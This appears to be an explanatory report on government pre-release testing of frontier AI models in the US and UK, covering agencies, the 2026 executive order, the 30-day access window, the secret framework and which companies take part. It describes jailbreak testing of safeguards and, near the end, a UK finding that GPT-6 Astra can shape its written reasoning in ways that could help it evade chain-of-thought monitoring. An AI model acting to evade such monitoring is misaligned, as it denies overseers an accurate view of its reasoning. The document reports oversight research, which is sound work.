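# Government review of frontier AI models before release: who takes part, who is left out and what stays secret

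## What pre-release review is and which bodies do it

Pre-release review, also called pre-deployment review, is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by or for a government before its developer releases it. In the United States, this work began in a Commerce Department office now usually called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it. Both offices depend on developers agreeing to hand over models early. A presidential order of June 2, 2026, and an unpublished framework completed by that August have since given US security agencies a leading role.

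These reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model of 2024 would not count as one in 2026. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software, answer questions about chemistry and look for weaknesses in a computer network. Developers do not program these abilities in one by one, and they often learn how strong an ability is only by testing the trained model.

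Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, so if a tester finds a dangerous ability after release, the developer can still add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work. Anyone can then download them, run them on private machines and retrain them, and nobody can recall the copies.

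### What a government tester does with a model

Most of the work consists of capability tests, in which evaluators set the model tasks and measure how far it gets. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common type of cyber test, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Each exercise isolates one skill, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds cyber ranges, which are mock networks where an attack takes many steps in the right order. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to the takeover of a simulated corporate network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The evaluators give the model access to the network, tell it to attack, cap the amount of text it may process, and count the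 steps it completes over repeated attempts.

Evaluators test biology and chemistry risks indirectly because they can't let a model help build a pathogen to see whether it works. They ask the model expert-level questions and compare its answers with those of researchers. They also try to estimate what the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI's earlier name) called counterfactual impact, meaning how much more a malicious person could do with the model than without it. By December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models were outscoring PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't previously have done.

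Safeguard tests cover the protections around those abilities, such as training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and filters that block dangerous answers. Evaluators try to get past these protections, looking above all for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in a later generation, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

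That last result explains why developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write an attack, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have written one. Without the refusals, the evaluator can measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past its protections or stole it.

Reviewers then report their findings to the developer. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI jointly identified security problems in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers. According to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, both companies made improvements as a result and published accounts of them. OpenAI's account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes the work as part of a voluntary agreement.

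### How the US arrangement grew

The American arrangement began with voluntary commitments that President Joe Biden's White House announced on July 21, 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to do internal and external security testing before release, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The testing was to cover biological and cyber risks, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The commitments were not binding and applied only to models more powerful than the frontier models of the time.

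Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, told the journalist David Sanger (2026) that the White House already knew they would not be enough, and that this was why Biden followed up with an executive order. The order required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests, but did not provide for the government to run independent ones. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) carries a correction on this point.

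The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST after the order, handled government testing. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced its first agreements with developers, which were separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

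That November it added the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government specialists. The founding members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The trade publication MeriTalk said the taskforce's remit ranged from nuclear and biological security to cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. NIST reported that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

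President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complaining that national security had been used to justify "censorship and regulations" for too long. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* changed the institute's duties less than his tone suggested. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the core function as largely unchanged, which seems right for testing.

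On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, so five companies now had agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate models before and after they become public and do related research. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations that Lutnick had assigned to CAISI a year earlier.

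By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST gave this figure after describing work both before and after release and did not say how many evaluations belonged to each, so it is not a count of pre-release reviews.

In late September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI was then renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation is still more familiar. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks in almost the same words as in June 2025.

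### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute reports on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and publishes some of its testing tools. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025.

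The institute's original remit was wider than the one Lutnick later gave CAISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early evaluations: misuse, harms to society, the security of the systems, and the possible loss of human control over them. The paper also says that the institute is "not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It also cannot insist on seeing a model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

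### Mythos and the turn to cyber capability

Until spring 2026, cyber risk was one concern among several, alongside biology and chemistry. On April 7, Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Over a few weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's own developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

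Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The reasoning behind this staggered access also applies to the government's later interest. A model that finds flaws is equally useful for patching them and for breaking in. If defenders get it first, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers have the same tool. Timing therefore matters in cyber policy, but the same advantage is harder to gain in biology, where no one can issue a patch.

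The thousands of vulnerabilities are Anthropic's own count, though it published details of some that had already been fixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview separately and found that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results showed that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but not how it would perform against well-defended ones. Performance was still improving when the model reached its processing limit, so an attacker who could pay for more computing power might have got further.

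The pace of progress also worried officials. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With two companies at that level, the problem no longer depended on whether Anthropic held back one model.

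The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups in late April. It was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models for federal, state and local government. Two unnamed sources gave Axios these details, and one said the framework had been in the works before Mythos appeared. Mythos therefore probably sped up a change that had already begun, but it did make cyber capabilities the focus of review. The June order tied the threshold for review to a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and did not mention biology or chemistry.

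### Evaluation, review and licensing

Public argument about these arrangements often runs together three different activities.

Evaluation means measuring a model, which can be done after its release. CAISI, for instance, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the weights came out on June 16, 2026, so its findings could not affect the release.

In a pre-release review, evaluators test a model early enough for the developer to fix a safeguard, postpone the launch or decide who should get access first. The evaluators may press their concerns, but the developer makes the decision.

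Licensing is permission that the law requires. Sanger compares it to the rules for drug companies in the United States, which may not approve their own medicines, and for Boeing, which may not certify its own aircraft. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which future AI systems would be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Other officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block them, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

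The order Trump signed four weeks later provides for government access to models without a veto over their release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, calls for a voluntary framework and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Releasing a model without offering it for review therefore does not violate the order.

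## How the 2026 US review works, step by step

Section 3 of the June order sets up the review. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to produce a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework through which developers could offer models for review. The government uses the measurements to decide which models it wants to see, and the framework covers what happens once a developer agrees to show one.

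### Who sets the test and who makes the decision

The order assigns the drafting to three departments. The Treasury takes part directly. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Department of Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks.

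These three must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, who heads ONCD), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST). The order therefore includes CAISI only through its parent agency, NIST, and only for consultation.

The order's "benchmarking process" must assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets evaluators compare models. Because this one is classified, a developer can't simply run it to check whether its model is above the threshold.

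Other laws set their thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains. Laws in California and New York, and a bill that Illinois had just passed, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Developers can calculate this number before training starts. A capability threshold can catch a model that becomes dangerous with relatively little computing power, but developers can't calculate in advance whether a model will meet it. The order therefore requires the framework to give developers a way to find out whether a model still under development would qualify.

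The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and other representatives of the Department of War. Treasury and Commerce are not on that list, although both help design the process.

The order is slightly unclear about what the director determines. The director's power certainly covers the threshold, because the sentence granting it comes straight after the one about setting the threshold. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) and other commentators think the power also covers designating individual models. That is the natural reading, since the threshold has no other use, but the order doesn't describe a separate procedure for judging a particular model. It also doesn't say who will do the technical work of building the benchmark or what resources they will have, gaps that the Congressional Research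 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised with lawmakers.

### How the window came to be 30 days

The length of the government's access changed most during the drafting. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* relayed reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory. By May the plan was voluntary, and the draft Trump was due to sign on May 21 allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. He rejected it hours before the planned signing. BGR says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, and Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, but the order he signed on June 2 allowed 30.

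BGR found one other notable change, which is that the May draft had officials consult the director of NIST directly, whereas the signed order goes through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order without changing much of it, because the government still sets the standard for a covered model and still helps choose who gets early access.

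The difference between 90 and 30 days matters a good deal because these companies release models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first outside organisations on September 3, 2026. A 90-day window before that date would have opened on June 5, before the company had released its previous major model, GPT-5.6.

### What the 30 days count down to

The order provides for government access up to 30 days before developers plan to release a covered model "to other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive the model early, for example to secure critical infrastructure. Many accounts wrongly describe the window as ending at public release. Breaking Defense (2026) described early access "for 30 days prior to publication", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described a programme for sharing models before their release to the public.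 Latham & Watkins notes that the window ends at release to trusted partners, so government access comes at an earlier stage of distribution.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on March 1, 2027, and to the public on March 29.

| Rule | Window opens | Days before partner release |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected May draft | December 1, 2026 | 90 |
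| Signed June order | January 30, 2027 | 30 |
| Length some in industry sought | February 15, 2027 | 14 |
| Common misreading of the June order, counting back from public release | February 27, 2027 | 2 |

Under the signed order, the government could have the model 30 days before any partner and 58 days before public release. Under the misreading, government testers would get only a two-day head start on the partners. If they found something serious after that, the partners would already have copies of the model or accounts on the developer's service.

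Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order. The window is counted back from the developer's planned release date, which gives the developer control over the timing. The order doesn't say what happens to the government's access if that date slips. It also doesn't set a length for the partner stage, which might last a couple of days or months.

### Trusted partners and the handling of the model

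Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order says the choice is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it has no selection criteria and no procedure for settling disagreements between the two sides. Section 2 offers some clue to who the partners might be. It directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

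Section 2 also has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. These provisions fit the reasoning behind Anthropic's staggered release of Mythos. Most of the patching could happen during the partner stage, which is another reason it matters that the 30 days come before it.

While the government has a model, the order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk (theft or misuse by people with authorised access). It also calls for limits on use and disclosure. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also said that developers who take part might face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data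 and the results of their own attempts to break its safeguards.

Developers may care as much about limits on how the government uses their models as about security. On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore examines new models and could also end up using them. The order leaves the question of what the agency may do with a model during those 30 days, besides test it, to be settled in the framework.

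### If testers and developer disagree on day 30

Suppose that on March 1 the testers in the invented example still think the model's safeguards are too weak, and the developer disagrees. The order has no rule for this. It doesn't provide for an extension, require the developer to fix what the testers found, or name an official to settle the dispute.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, so the developer is free to release the model. But under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so the developer can't use it to challenge the testers. A company that thinks the NSA director wrongly designated its model, or that the review has taken too long, would have to sue under another law, as would a hospital or bank that wanted to be a trusted partner.

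The government can also put pressure on developers outside the order. The Congressional Research Service mentions, as a separate approach, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, based on a single unnamed source, that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI in June, before the August framework existed, to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners.

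OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told CNBC how the two sides handled their differences over that model. Testers would report a problem, and OpenAI would either propose a fix or argue that the behaviour was "a good behavior to have" (quoted in Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*). He said the company made "many changes", but Smillie (2026) points out in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that he gave no details. Altman's account suggests a negotiation in which both sides wanted a release. It doesn't cover what would have happened if the testers had rejected one of OpenAI's arguments and OpenAI had refused to change the model. The August framework may contain a procedure for that, but its text isn't public.

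### What the August framework reportedly contains

Officials told reporters that they finished the framework by the deadline, and in early August the White House went through it with companies at a staff-level meeting. The fullest account of its contents is Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on several unnamed people who had heard about the meetings. No official has publicly confirmed the details.

According to these sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The leading model changes every few months, so an unchanged model might qualify in spring but not in autumn. "National security risk" could mean only the cyber capabilities named in the June order, or it could also include biology, chemistry and other dangers that the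 order leaves out. The reported definition may therefore cover more kinds of risk than the order does, but it covers fewer kinds of model because it excludes open-weight ones.

It is also unclear how this definition fits with the classified threshold. The framework's wording may be only a general description, while the NSA's benchmark determines which models are covered. The vagueness would then matter less to a developer who can ask the NSA for an answer, but just as much to everyone else. If officials can instead rely on the general wording alone, they have wide discretion over whom to invite.

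The sources also said that during the review the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who used it, and limit employees' access. Axios did not specify whose employees these were. Government staff seem most likely, given the order's concern with insider risk, but a limit on the developer's own staff would be a much heavier burden, because it could interrupt work on the model for up to a month.

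At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so test results from an early version may not apply to the released one. Testing a near-final model leaves less time for repairs, though. A developer can add a filter or tighten a refusal in days, but if testers find a problem that requires new training, the launch date will probably have to move. The request is also slightly at odds with the order, which lets developers ask about models still "under development". Developers may be able to ask early whether the government will want to see a model and submit it only when it is nearly done.

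Axios' sources said that various administration officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. That matches how the order spreads out roles. Involving many officials may bring in more expertise, but it also makes it harder for a developer to know whose objection counts. After the GPT-5.6 talks, Altman thanked the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury. The NSA director doesn't have to consult either of them about the threshold.

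### Published, classified and withheld

The June order classifies only part of the review. It does not classify the framework. Asked about the framework's contents, an unnamed White House official did not claim that it was classified, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

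| Class | What belongs to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The agencies' roles, the limit of 30 days, the joint choice of partners, the clause against mandatory licensing | Text of the June order |
| Classified | The benchmarking process and, as Axios reads the order, the threshold for a covered model | Text of the June order, with some interpretation |
| Unclassified but withheld | The August framework, including its definition of a covered model and its rules for handling models | The order's silence on classification and the unnamed official's remark |

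The threshold needs the qualification in the table because the order uses "classified" to describe the benchmarking process, not the threshold itself. Officials could in principle keep the tests secret and publish a rough description of the level that triggers a review. Latham & Watkins expected that officials might never disclose the precise threshold. The order lets officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some people outside government may know more than the public.

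Some results of individual reviews presumably draw on the classified benchmark, while others may be ordinary findings about a jailbreak or a faulty filter. The public may not see either kind. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether one took place.

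Several groups tried to get the framework published in September 2026. On September 9, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the political left and right was asking for its release. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also wrote to the White House. The White House had no plan to publish the framework. CBS News reported on September 10 that the text was still unavailable, and officials had not answered its repeated requests for comment. That report is the latest firm confirmation of the framework's status, and it is unclear whether officials revised the document or released any of it between then and early December.

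### The review of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best-documented model to go through a US government review since officials completed the framework, but the record is thin. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies", which it did not name, and selected safety organisations to test the model.

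On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, but leaves out the government's review. The summary OpenAI published at launch, *Safety overview* (2026), also leaves out the review.

Altman confirmed in an interview that the administration had reviewed Astra, as reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary: "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had not raised anything the company needed to change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum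 LessWrong, quotes Brockman calling the review the "standard testing process together with the government".

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders, on September 3, and paying customers were due to follow "in the coming days". This looks like a very short version of the partner stage described in the June order. But OpenAI runs Daybreak itself, and neither the company nor the government has said whether officials helped choose the organisations.

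If the government began testing only after OpenAI's announcement on August 7, it had at most 27 days before the Daybreak release, which would fit the order's window. The testing may have started earlier. Nobody has said publicly which agencies did the testing, whether the NSA director formally designated Astra a covered frontier model, or whether the testers followed the August framework. A designation seems likely because Astra can build attacks on hardened systems.

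Brockman's remark is hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-5.6 needed "many changes", while Astra, a far stronger model, apparently needed none. Perhaps OpenAI had already fixed what the testers would have found, having spent weeks on safeguards and learned from the previous round. The testers may also have examined less or had too little time. As The Next Web pointed out, officials had no approval to withhold, so "no changes requested" is a weaker result than a pass.

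The public knows much more about the other outside tests of Astra, because OpenAI described them in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Irregular, a private security lab, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. UK AISI studied whether people could monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra followed instructions to write that reasoning in a particular way in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier model, which suggests that Astra has more control over what a monitor sees.

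UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it didn't directly test whether the model could evade it. It warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps. These caveats let readers judge how far to rely on the British findings. There is nothing comparable for the American review, only the recollections of two executives whose company wanted to release the model.

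OpenAI later made its own decision, under its own safety standard, to hold back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

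## Who takes part and who is left out

OpenAI could describe its review of Astra because it has dealt with the government's testers since 2024, which few other companies have done. US officials have worked with developers through four overlapping groups: companies with CAISI testing agreements; companies that reportedly commented on a draft of the August framework; companies at the White House briefing on August 4; and signatories of the Accord, a voluntary statement of September 29, 2026, on internal controls and outside audits. Public announcements identify the companies in the first and last groups, but the only accounts of who commented on the draft or attended the briefing come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

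### Four groups of companies

Five companies have announced CAISI agreements: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that officials were pressing Meta by email to sign one too. Meta was then the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). Hale reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026) that Meta hoped to sign soon, but there is no public confirmation that it did. Any later agreements may be hard to spot, because CAISI has removed documentation about its agreements, according to reports cited by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna in *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026).

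Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly commented on a draft of the framework in late July, but this is the least certain of the four lists. Just before the August 4 briefing, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. Both reports could be true if the three companies commented on an outline or on particular questions without seeing the full text, but nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy.

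Reports of who attended the briefing also differ, even within *Fortune*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and "other leading AI companies". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a variety of smaller companies, but not Google. Neither article presents its list as complete, so Google and Microsoft may both have attended.

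It is less clear how many companies attended the meeting. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework, which doesn't fit well with Forlini's "variety" of smaller firms. Axios referred to staff-level meetings in the plural, so officials may have briefed different companies separately.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the name under which xAI signed) as the Accord's signatories. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House later listed the same six after a meeting about carrying out the Accord, with SpaceX in place of SpaceXAI.

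| Company | CAISI agreement | Reported comments on the draft, late July | Briefing on August 4 | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes | On Nolan's list, not on Forlini's | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, since May 2026 | No report | On Forlini's list, not on Nolan's | No |
| xAI | Yes, since May 2026 | No report | On neither list | Yes, as SpaceXAI |
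| Meta | Hoped to sign in June 2026; not confirmed | No report | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | None announced | No report | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller companies | None announced | No report | Some, unnamed, according to Forlini | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every column, whichever report of the briefing is right. Microsoft has agreed to government testing but has not signed the Accord. The AI chipmaker Nvidia has signed it but has not announced a testing agreement. Amazon and Inflection, which joined the White House commitments of 2023, are not named on any of these lists.

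### Taking part without submitting a model

None of these memberships proves that a company has handed over a particular model. A CAISI agreement makes testing possible, and at a briefing, a company learns what the government would like it to do. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, but under it each company can still decide model by model whether to hand one over. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not said when companies would start using the framework.

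The best evidence that a company takes part is its own statement about a named model. OpenAI has confirmed that the government reviewed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini noted. The government also examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but not through a voluntary review before launch. In June the administration effectively took both off the market with export controls, then worked with the company on their security before allowing access again.

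Herald Business relayed a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted their latest models to CAISI by June. For xAI and Microsoft, this is much weaker evidence than a company statement about a specific model. Their silence doesn't count against the report, because companies don't have to disclose reviews. A company that submits every model can therefore look the same from outside as one that submits none.

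### Open-weight models and models below the threshold

Axios' sources said the framework excludes open models, which would leave some developers outside the review. They said it also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The June order, as published in the Federal Register, doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones. It refers simply to "AI models", and its clause against mandatory licensing covers their "publication" and "distribution". If the sources are right, officials narrowed the programme when they wrote the framework.

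The exclusion applies to individual models rather than whole companies, so a developer could submit a closed flagship model and still publish the weights of a smaller one without review. It affects American companies that release weights as well as Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit any models.

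Government testers could technically examine an open-weight model before release as they would any other, because its weights are private until the developer publishes them. A separate agreement with CAISI looks like the most plausible route, because NIST describes those agreements as covering frontier and commercial AI systems and mentions no exception for open weights. Once the weights are public, the government can test the model without the developer's help. Khanna's letter cites a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

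The review also leaves out developers whose models aren't capable enough, which will probably include many companies, Axios' sources said. Some may be glad, since the government won't ask to hold their models for up to a month. But they also won't get testers' findings about their models, and they have no say in choosing early partners.

A written provision lets developers in this group ask officials whether a model qualifies, and Latham & Watkins told developers that they should expect to need to ask. But the June order doesn't name an office that takes such requests. It left the decision on whether a model qualifies to the director of the NSA, while in May NIST had described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. OpenAI already has contacts for both testing and the decision, but a start-up training its first very capable model may not know whom to ask first.

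### Companies without an invitation

A developer with a powerful closed model can still be left out if nobody briefs it. Companies that officials didn't invite on August 4 still didn't know what the framework contained, according to Axios. Semafor noted that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

An uninvited start-up that wants to offer a model that might qualify for review would have to approach the government without having read the rules for handling the model. Nolan interpreted the reported limit on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, a start-up that uses its unreleased model to write most of its software could lose that help for weeks. An invited company could plan around the restriction or argue against it at the briefing.

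Nobody has published the criteria for invitations, so it is unclear whether officials chose companies by the strength of their models, their existing agreements or something else. Others could still be invited. Forlini reported that attendees had discussed a future event, and Semafor's sources said the invitations mentioned a related event without specifying it. For now, those left out have to ask officials for a briefing, which officials can grant or refuse.

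### Foreign developers, users and governments

The June order refers to "AI developers" without requiring them to be American. To take part, a Chinese company would have to give US security agencies an unreleased model, which it seems unlikely to do voluntarily. A developer in an allied country might be more willing. The order's wording would allow such a developer to ask for a review, but neither the order nor the reports of the framework cover how officials would treat the request.

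Nationality has mattered more for who may use American models. In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg. The block relied on export controls, which can require companies to get a licence before sharing sensitive technology with foreign people or organisations, even inside the United States. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later relaxed the block on Mythos 5, he explicitly allowed access for Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Reddie reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Without that permission, some Anthropic employees could apparently have been denied access to their own company's model.

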